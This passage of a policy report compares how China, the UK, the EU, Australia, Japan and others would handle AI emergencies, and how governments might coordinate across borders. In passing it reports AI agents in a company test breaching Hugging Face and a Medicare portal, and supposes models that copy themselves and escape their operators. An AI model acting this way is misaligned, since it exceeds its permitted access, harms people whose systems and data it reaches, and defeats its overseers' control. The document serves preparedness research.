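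Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, applied the four phases to AI in guidelines that it drafted in December 2024 and issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, such as tampering with a model, and four levels of severity. TC260 asks companies to prepare before an emergency, monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically, act quickly and then review their response. But the guidelines are only guidance, and they are for companies that offer generative AI, not for the officials who would have to deal with those companies.

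China's binding rules on AI mostly concern matters other than emergency preparedness. Since August 2023, companies whose public AI services could sway opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment. A recommended standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks to check for, in areas such as content, discrimination and fair business practice. An earlier draft had also mentioned models that copy themselves, write malware or help to make biological weapons.

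In early 2026, an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data, and central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. Zhang and colleagues report that the regulators moved fast. The episode is decent evidence that China can issue a warning and control what state bodies install. It is weaker evidence that China could contain an escaped agent, because nobody had to find OpenClaw or take it from someone who refused to give it up.

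### Could developers' safety policies do the early work?

Zhang and colleagues propose using frontier safety policies for the first two phases. In such a policy, a developer states in advance which abilities would make its model dangerous, how it will test for them, and which safeguards it will add if the model develops them. For example, a company might promise to restrict access to any model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

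The thresholds and planned safeguards would count as prevention and preparedness, and the repeated tests as monitoring and early warning. If a model crossed a threshold, the company would already know what to do. One advantage, which Clarke would recognise, is that nobody has to supply a probability. Zhang and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky, who argued that such "if-then commitments" let people prepare for catastrophic risks without agreeing on whether those risks are imminent.

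China could enforce such policies through its existing registration process. To register a model, a company has to submit documents and pass a security assessment. Zhang and colleagues propose that the documents include a safety policy with several thresholds beyond the model's present abilities. They would also add tests for catastrophic risk to the assessment. A developer that lacked the policy or failed the tests could not offer its model to the public.

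Their comparison of the tests to China's earthquake detection network is too generous, because an earthquake sensor picks up a tremor that has already started. A capability test shows what a model could do, which is more like finding that a town stands on a fault. OpenAI had a policy with such thresholds more than a year before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company still took nine days to realise that they were involved.

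Registration also comes too late to cover internal testing. The agents in that attack were taking part in a company's own test, and a Chinese developer would not have had to register anything before running a similar one. Zhang and colleagues want precautions throughout research and development, but a regulator whose only sanction is refusing registration would struggle to enforce them before release.

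Companies may not keep their promises either. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 companies agreed to publish safety policies. By December 2025, eight of them had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy's commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that such policies should be written into binding rules.

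They also concede that safety policies do much less for response and recovery. By their own analogy, they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes. For these later phases, they suggest that cloud providers cut off computing power to a runaway model, that companies arrange in advance for vetted outside experts to help in an emergency, and that reviews avoid blaming staff so that people speak honestly. A government could adopt all of these measures, but someone would still have to choose the official who makes these decisions.

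### Lead departments and COBR in the United Kingdom

The British government decides in advance which department leads on each main kind of emergency, so the health department leads on a pandemic. If an emergency is too big for one department, ministers and officials meet in COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, and the prime minister or the lead minister chairs the meeting. COBR has no legal powers of its own, but a body like it would have given the American agencies in the invented water-pump case a place to discuss their disagreement and someone to settle it.

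Under this arrangement, no department is the obvious lead for an escaped AI agent. The science department would be a natural choice, since its AI risk register includes loss of control, but the health department could also claim the lead if hospitals were failing, as could the Home Office if ministers suspected a crime. The Cabinet Office can settle such disputes, but someone must first alert it to the emergency. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, warned that the science department lacked an up-to-date central picture of AI incidents, and called for a reporting system.

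The UK's arrangements are mostly administrative, so ministers can change most of them without Parliament. The Civil Contingencies Act requires police forces, councils and health bodies to assess risks and write emergency plans, but it doesn't mention AI or designate a lead ministry.

The government's 2025 Resilience Action Plan is more promising for AI than the risk register, which requires evidence of how likely a risk is. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the plan adds a National Capabilities Assessment, which examines whether the whole government could respond to an emergency. The 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and a red team challenged the results for the first time. Even without an estimate of how likely an emergency is, this kind of assessment can find gaps in the response, such as having nobody who can disconnect a rented machine at night.

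It will find this only if the assessors ask. Mengesha and colleagues think that extending the method to AI would require little new beyond a broad enough set of AI scenarios. The government's existing study, *AI Scenarios 2030*, describes five possible worlds but gives little detail on what officials would need to be able to do in them. Mengesha and colleagues compared their own hypothetical emergencies with those worlds and found that each could happen in at least two of the five, so officials can't dismiss the emergencies as outside the futures their government considers. The emergencies did fit "Take-off" better than "Slow Burn", though, so an official who expects slow progress in AI would have some reason to prepare for them later.

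### Which European body would coordinate?

The EU does not appear to have designated one body to coordinate an AI crisis. At least four would probably take part:

- The Council of the European Union, where national governments meet, can activate its arrangements for political crises. The country that holds the rotating presidency then takes the chair.
- EU-CyCLONe is a network of the national authorities that manage large cyber crises.
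- The Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre works around the clock and arranges rescue teams and supplies for countries that ask for help.
- The European AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models and receives their reports of serious incidents.

The Council is the closest of these to a lead authority. But it coordinates governments that remain responsible for their own security, and it can't order a French ministry to help a German one.

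EU law is firmest on cyberattacks. The NIS2 directive requires every member state to name an authority for large cyber crises and adopt a national plan. In 2025 governments also agreed on a non-binding blueprint for handling such crises together. These arrangements would cover an AI agent disabling networks in several countries reasonably well.

If a developer in Paris told the AI Office that it could no longer stop one of its models, but nothing had failed yet, the EU's cyber crisis network might see no reason to act. European law defines a large-scale cyber incident by the disruption it causes or its impact on member states. The AI Office would understand the danger better than anyone, but it is a regulator rather than an emergency service.

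The EU's code of practice could help officials plan. Developers that sign it define levels of risk based on what their models can do, including at least one level that no current model has reached. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers must also estimate when their models might go beyond the highest level, so that the authorities can prepare. If a company expected this to happen in a year, a government would have a rough deadline for its response plan. Most emergency planners have less to go on than that, although the estimate could easily be wrong and comes from a company with an interest in the answer.

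### Australia's framework before and after Medicare

The *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (2025) covers crises of every kind and names a lead minister and a coordinating agency for each listed hazard. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which publishes the framework, reviews it each year. Its definition of a crisis includes "technology-caused" events, so an AI emergency could qualify, but AI was not on the list of hazards in February 2026.

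For an unlisted hazard, PM&C and the national emergency agency choose a coordinator based on where the consequences mainly fall. This rule is sensible for a pandemic started with the help of AI, because the health authorities would clearly take it on. It is less useful when an AI agent has entered a dozen networks but damaged nothing, because there are no consequences yet on which to base the choice.

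*Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' part of the National AI Plan of December 2025, presents this framework as the government's means of preparing for AI incidents. The Strategist's article, published two months later, argued that officials would in practice fall back on their arrangements for cyberattacks, where the cybersecurity minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates. Those arrangements cover events that affect the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data, and a chatbot teaching somebody to make a biological weapon would affect none of these.

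That example is convincing, but another in The Strategist, a model that copies itself and escapes its operator, is less clear. A copy that takes over other people's machines has compromised them, so the cyber definition would probably apply. The Medicare breach also fitted the definition, because the agent opened files that were not public. The handling of that breach supports the article's other argument, that the cyber process involves the wrong people. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email arrived.

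The article proposes listing AI as a separate hazard with its own crisis plan. Officials would get to know AI developers and data centre operators beforehand, and agree on who may authorise measures such as restricting a model or returning a service to an earlier version. They would practise the plan in the national exercise programme. The government would also review its critical infrastructure law so that it clearly covers large providers of AI computing. This could matter a good deal because the law already lets the government, as a last resort, direct the owners of critical assets during a serious cyber incident.

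After the breach, Albanese ordered a rapid review, which the AI Safety Institute helped carry out. The review's title in PM&C's *Terms of Reference* refers to "an AI-driven cyber incident", so the government was still treating the case as a cyber incident. On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but it did not release the findings behind them.

The third recommendation asks the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the document creates no duty to report and sets no starting date. Another recommendation raises the possibility of making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from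 doing harm.

Ministers went further in their own announcement. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* describes a proposed regulator that could impose significant penalties on developers. Developers would have to let outsiders evaluate their models, disclose rogue behaviour rapidly and keep security controls in place at every stage of development. The last duty could cover a test like the one in July, which many existing rules do not. The regulator needs legislation, and in September ministers intended to introduce a bill on AI standards by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027, The Insider reported, citing the broadcaster ABC.

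Without having to wait for Parliament, the Department of Home Affairs ordered a stocktake of government systems, due by March 2027, to find weaknesses that AI agents could exploit. Such a stocktake might have caught the flaw in the Medicare portal, which iTnews describes as an older one.

These measures would make breaches rarer and reports faster, and a regulator could fine OpenAI for reporting late, but they don't establish which official should respond to a report. They also need skilled staff, and in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the head of the Australian Computer Society asks, "Where are those people in the plan?" Marles said the unreleased report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", but nobody outside the government can check this.

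### Japan's guidance for organisations

Japan has a law to promote AI, voluntary guidelines for businesses and a good deal of advice on incidents. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) treats incidents as inevitable, so it recommends that organisations work on limiting the damage as well as on prevention. It covers how well an organisation can observe and control its AI system.

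| | The organisation can control the system | The organisation cannot control the system |
|---|---|---|
| **It can observe the system** | It can contain the problem quickly and recover | It can see the problem but cannot intervene |
| **It cannot observe the system** | It can intervene, but may stop far more than necessary | Nobody is managing the problem |

The laboratory company in the invented hospital incident belongs in the lower left of the grid, because it could cancel keys but did not know which ones the agent held. More monitoring would have helped it. A government that has found a copied model on a foreign server that it has no power to disconnect belongs in the upper right. It needs legal powers or cooperation from the country where the server is.

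The Japan AI Safety Institute also notes that many AI incidents first look like ordinary cyber incidents, and that only later analysis links them to AI. It defines a "posture" for incident response as a state in which the functions actually operate, not just an organisation chart. A more questionable idea is an "AI as an Incident Judge", a system that would work out the cause of an incident and decide how to limit its effects. It could react faster than people, but responders would then have to check a second AI system's decisions.

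The document is a conceptual framework, mainly for organisations that use AI, and practical guides are expected to follow. Policymakers may borrow from it, but it does not assign roles to ministries in a national emergency. South Korea has gone further with its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, which legally requires developers of the largest models to maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents.

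### Laws, plans, guidance and proposals compared

| | Law in force | Published plan | Guidance | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Emergency Response Law; registration and assessment of public AI services | National Emergency Response Plan, with AI on a list for monitoring and prevention | TC260's response guidelines | Compulsory safety policies and tests for catastrophic risk |
| United Kingdom | Civil Contingencies Act, for emergencies in general | Resilience Action Plan | Lead-department and COBR arrangements | AI scenarios for the capabilities assessment; an incident-reporting system |
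| European Union | AI Act; duty on each state to have a cyber crisis plan | National cyber crisis plans | Code of practice; cyber crisis blueprint | None reported |
| Australia | Critical infrastructure law, which does not single out AI | Crisis framework; National AI Plan | None reported | AI crisis plan; safety regulator; mandatory reporting |
| Japan | Law to promote AI | None reported | Approach to incident response; business guidelines | None reported |

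### A survey of 24 countries

The widest comparison so far is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers from Beijing and Cambridge led the work. They assessed 24 countries, 13 of them rich, using information public by 31 August 2026. For each of 22 indicators, they answered several yes-or-no questions about a country and placed it in one of five tiers. They describe the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

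For the emergency-response indicator, assessors looked for six things: an emergency plan that covers AI, rules for coordination between agencies, an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, a real AI incident that officials had handled since then, a review afterwards, and a record of recovery. To reach the second tier, a country needs the plan, either an exercise or a real incident, and at least one of coordination, review and recovery. Around 40 per cent of countries met this standard, which would be ten of the 24 based on the published totals.

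| Indicator | Countries in the top two tiers | What the second tier requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI risks | 16 | An official body that monitors them and a risk report, plus regular publication or warnings |
| Emergency response and recovery | 10 (implied) | A plan that covers AI, some practice and one supporting arrangement |
| Incident reporting | 6 | An official channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of an incident that officials received or handled |
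| Registration and auditing of AI systems | 6 | A public register and actual audits or inspections |
| Control over deployment | 5 | Rules for stopping or restricting a system, and evidence that officials have used such a measure |

More governments monitor for danger than are visibly ready to respond to it. Only a quarter of the countries reached the top two tiers for incident reporting, so at least four of the ten countries with emergency arrangements lack a stable way to learn about incidents. Their responses could start weeks late, as Australia's did.

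The emergency-response figure probably overstates how prepared countries are, because it gives credit for plans that look good on paper, as Alaska's oil spill plan would have. A country would reach the second tier if its cyber plan had a page on AI, its ministries had a written rule for coordinating, and its officials had once spent two hours discussing a hypothetical chatbot failure. It would do so even if the duty officer had no phone number for any AI developer. The top tier doesn't require an exercise if officials have handled a real incident.

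For incident reporting, the tiers may instead understate what a country does. A country can't reach the second tier unless officials publish something about an incident that was reported to them or that they handled. There are good reasons to keep incident reports confidential, but a government that did so would not qualify even if it received them every week. Some governments also keep emergency plans secret. The World Internet Conference accepts that a "no" means only that the assessors found no evidence in the sources they searched.

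The survey also excluded general cybersecurity and data-protection rules that do not mention AI. This keeps it focused on AI, but gives countries no credit for ordinary cyber rules that would work well against an AI agent. The countries' results are not fully independent, because EU regulations count for France, Germany and Italy. The organisers chose countries partly because information about them was available, so the shares are weak evidence about the rest of the world. Companies including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed to the report, but it contains no overall ranking that they might have wanted to influence.

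Australia was one of the 24 countries. When the survey closed, its government had not yet heard about the Medicare breach, and the assessors could not have learned from public documents how long OpenAI's email would go unread.

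## How would governments work together when an incident crosses borders?

A lead authority can settle disputes between its own government's departments, but it can't give orders abroad. An AI system's developer, the machines it runs on, the people it harms and any attacker directing it can each be in a different country. The Medicare breach involved no attacker, but officials in Canberra still had to get the facts from a company in San Francisco.

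### One incident in four countries

The following case is invented. A criminal group in Brazil steals a customer's account with an American AI developer. It rents machines in Singapore and uses the developer's model to run agents that break into the scheduling system of a Chinese port. The cranes stop at 01:00 UTC. By 04:00 the port's investigators know that the attack is coming from Singapore and that the agents run on an American model, but not that the group behind it is in Brazil.

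| Time (UTC) | Who calls whom | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The port calls China's national computer emergency team | Report the attack |
| 04:30 | The Chinese team calls its counterpart in Singapore | Ask it to stop the machines and keep their records |
| 05:00 | Singapore's team calls the data centre | Copy the machines' memory, then disconnect them |
| 07:00 | Singapore's team calls the developer | Find out whose account it is and have the developer suspend it |
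| 08:00 | The developer calls the US government | Report the misuse and hand over the account records |
| 09:00 | Washington calls Beijing | Explain that the US government is not behind the attack |
| 11:00 | Washington calls Brasília | Ask the police to secure evidence and find the group |
| 15:00 | All four governments hold a joint call | Warn other ports and agree on what to tell the public |

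Governments have established channels for some of these calls. National computer emergency teams exchange warnings, and the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires each member to keep a contact available day and night to help preserve electronic evidence. The United States and Brazil have joined the convention, but China and Singapore have not.

The 09:00 call is the hardest because Beijing has known for five hours that an American model is attacking a Chinese port, and has heard nothing from Washington. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that "a deliberate attack was not underway". Suspending the account would end the attack, but a suspicious official might take the suspension as proof that the Americans had controlled the attack all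 along. The data centre's records would be more persuasive because they would show commands arriving from Brazil, and because neither government keeps those records.

If an AI agent had attacked the port without instructions, there would be no Brazilian group to blame. Washington would have to convince Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack, and most of the evidence would come from the American developer.

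### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In May 2026 Beijing confirmed that China and the United States would hold a formal dialogue on AI. Both countries were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" on 25 September, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington.

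ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese statements. They are almost identical, but the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout. China also promised the next exchange "in November", while the White House had written "by November". According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "SI" instead of "AI". Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* reports that China's foreign ministry had said only that it respected the American term.

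Chinese officials were also slower to talk about a hotline. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced one after talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng. When a reporter asked about it on 24 September, a foreign ministry spokesman would not confirm it and suggested asking the responsible department, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026). Four days later the commerce ministry confirmed the channel. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* adds that the dialogue comes under the trade talks, which He and Bessent lead, and that the two men had already held a first session. Neither man is an obvious contact for an overnight emergency such as an escaped AI agent, so the channel will need other staff.

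The statements do not define an incident. Bessent originally proposed a way for the U.S. and China to notify each other of AI incidents that might affect national security, according to the Egyptian site elbalad.news. He later suggested that the talks might cover agents nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

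Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about which incidents would lead one country to notify the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce far more notices, but it would let a government explain itself before anybody was hurt. Routine notices could go to technical staff, while an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, as Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, recommends.

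Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law, so the US government might have nothing to pass on until a company volunteered the information.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the AI dialogue. Afterwards he announced that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next session of the AI dialogue would be on 27 November. In early December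 it was still unclear, at least from English-language news, whether that session had taken place.

### What earlier hotlines achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. The two governments opened a direct teleprinter link the following year. They used text because written messages are harder to misunderstand than a hurried conversation through interpreters. Operators tested the link every hour.

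In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Washington would need to send a similar message in the port case, but a president might know very little about what a company's AI agent was doing, whereas Johnson knew what his aircraft were doing.

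The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. Their defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The equipment worked, but China was angry and declined to talk.

Relations between the two militaries have since improved. In September the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Defence officials discussed the subject for two days in Washington in early November. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

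Beijing may have its own reason to support the AI channel and arrangements for crisis communication. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* writes that Chinese officials fear American companies will develop powerful cyber tools and deny China access to them, leaving Chinese networks exposed.

Governments would be less likely to stop answering an AI channel during a dispute if technicians on both sides used it every week for minor incidents, because answering would then be routine rather than a political gesture. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, which is another reason to leave technical details out of a first warning.

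### Agreements that wait for a crisis

In the port case, a channel between two governments would leave out Singapore, which has the machines, and Brazil, which has the culprits. Chatham House, a London research institute, proposes that states draft wider agreements in advance and leave them "dormant" until a crisis creates the political will to adopt them. States could express support for a draft without yet settling who would enforce or pay for it.

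Chatham House sets three conditions for an agreement between states on responding to a crisis. States must settle the core of the agreement beforehand, including its scope, main obligations and wording. The rest should consist of modules that they can select and amend to suit the crisis. Whoever carries out the agreement must also be ready to use existing means of enforcement. Governments could also agree on "red lines", such as using AI to design a biological weapon, that would trigger a particular procedure if crossed.

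Its main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. An American-led draft existed years before enough governments were willing to adopt it, which saved time once they were. Kigali is a good precedent for the rules that governments might want after an AI disaster, but it dealt with a slow problem and took more than two years to come into force, so it is a poor guide to responding on the first day.

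States would need an agreement already in force to work together on the first day of an incident. A short one covering the port case might commit each government to keep a contact on duty, preserve records when another member asks, and answer within two hours, even if only partially. It could add that a warning is not an admission of responsibility, so that lawyers would have less reason to delay it. States could agree to all of this without agreeing on how to regulate AI.

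### A coordinator, an alert and a line that still works

*The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, a 2025 article, calls for a named global coordinator, shared criteria for an international alert, and communications that do not depend on the internet.

Governments could borrow the criteria from public health. Under the International Health Regulations, a country assesses an unusual outbreak by asking four questions. If at least two answers are yes, it must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. The AI versions below are illustrative.

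| Question about an outbreak | Possible question about an AI incident |
|---|---|
| Is the impact on public health serious? | Has the incident seriously harmed people or essential services? |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Did the AI system act in a way its operator did not expect? |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Could the system, or the same flaw, affect machines in another country? |
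| Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? | Might another government mistake the incident for an attack, or cut off services in response? |

An agent that had copied itself to a foreign server would meet the test even before it hurt anyone, because the answers to the second and third questions would be yes. Many trivial break-ins by agents would also meet it. The health rules deal with minor events by not treating every notification as an emergency. Countries notify WHO of many events, but its director-general, after hearing from experts, declares an international emergency for very few.

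A global AI coordinator with similar authority would face strong political opposition. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, while Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of it. A coordinator who could only receive calls, compare them and bring governments together might be acceptable to both countries. In the port case, that person could have connected the Chinese, Singaporean and American reports by mid-morning.

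The third and cheapest proposal is to use satellite telephones and radio to keep a few essential contacts in touch if rogue agents had compromised the usual networks or officials had shut down the internet. Because AI can imitate a voice convincingly, officials would need an agreed code or another way to check who was calling.

### What AI institutes and the UN can do now

Several governments, including those of the United States, Britain and Japan, launched a network of national AI institutes in 2024. China is not a member. The institutes test models together, and some have agreements with developers that give them access other public bodies lack. During an incident, they could help one another judge whether a file contains a working model or whether two countries are dealing with the same agent. But they have no collective mandate to respond and cannot order anyone to disconnect a machine.

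Chatham House proposes giving the institutes a formal role in crises and forming rapid-response teams from their experts, like the medical teams that WHO sends to outbreaks. It suggests starting with allies that already share intelligence. This is realistic, but teams drawn from allies would help least in a dispute between the United States and China, where neutral experts would be most useful.

Chatham House thinks the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write procedures for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty. The UN's scientific panel on AI could review what went wrong afterwards, and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance could host informal talks on a dormant agreement. This work would be slow, and Chatham House expects large meetings to be of little use in an emergency. The institutes and the UN could also run joint exercises, since the World Internet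 Conference found evident gaps in cross-border exercises and in how information about risks is shared.

### Would governments tell one another?

A sceptic might say none of this will matter, because a government whose company has lost control of an AI agent will hide it, and other governments will suspect the worst anyway.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not disclose the accident until the evening of 28 April, after monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout that morning and Swedish diplomats had started asking questions. Governments may hide an accident while they think they can get away with it. But within five months they had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which the Soviet Union signed. They acted quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines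 on the subject in 1985, which supports Chatham House's argument better than Kigali does.

A country that promptly reports a threat can face restrictions as a result. On 25 November 2021, South African scientists announced a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, in samples taken that month. Britain restricted travel from southern Africa the same evening, and the United States and the European Union followed the next day. South Africa complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill at detecting variants, and the variant spread around the world anyway. If a government reported an escaped AI agent, other countries could similarly ban its developers' products. An agreement could reduce the fear of such bans by committing members to restrict only the affected model for the first few days after a prompt warning.

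Suspicion is harder to remove. Chatham House notes that disputed accounts of how COVID-19 began fed political division and weakened the basis for a better response next time. The American and Chinese governments already distrust each other's AI. When Bessent announced the Shenzhen agreement in an interview, he also spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. A joint investigation is more likely to convince both sides if a third country holds some of the records, as Singapore does in the port case.

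The sceptic's argument is therefore strongest when other countries cannot detect the incident. Any country can measure radiation that drifts across its border, and laboratories in many countries can sequence a virus. An AI agent's traffic leaves traces on the machines it enters, but their owners may not notice, and they seldom know which model was behind it. If computer emergency teams shared descriptions of such traffic as routinely as Sweden measured radiation, a government would be less likely to keep an escape secret and so would have more reason to report it first.
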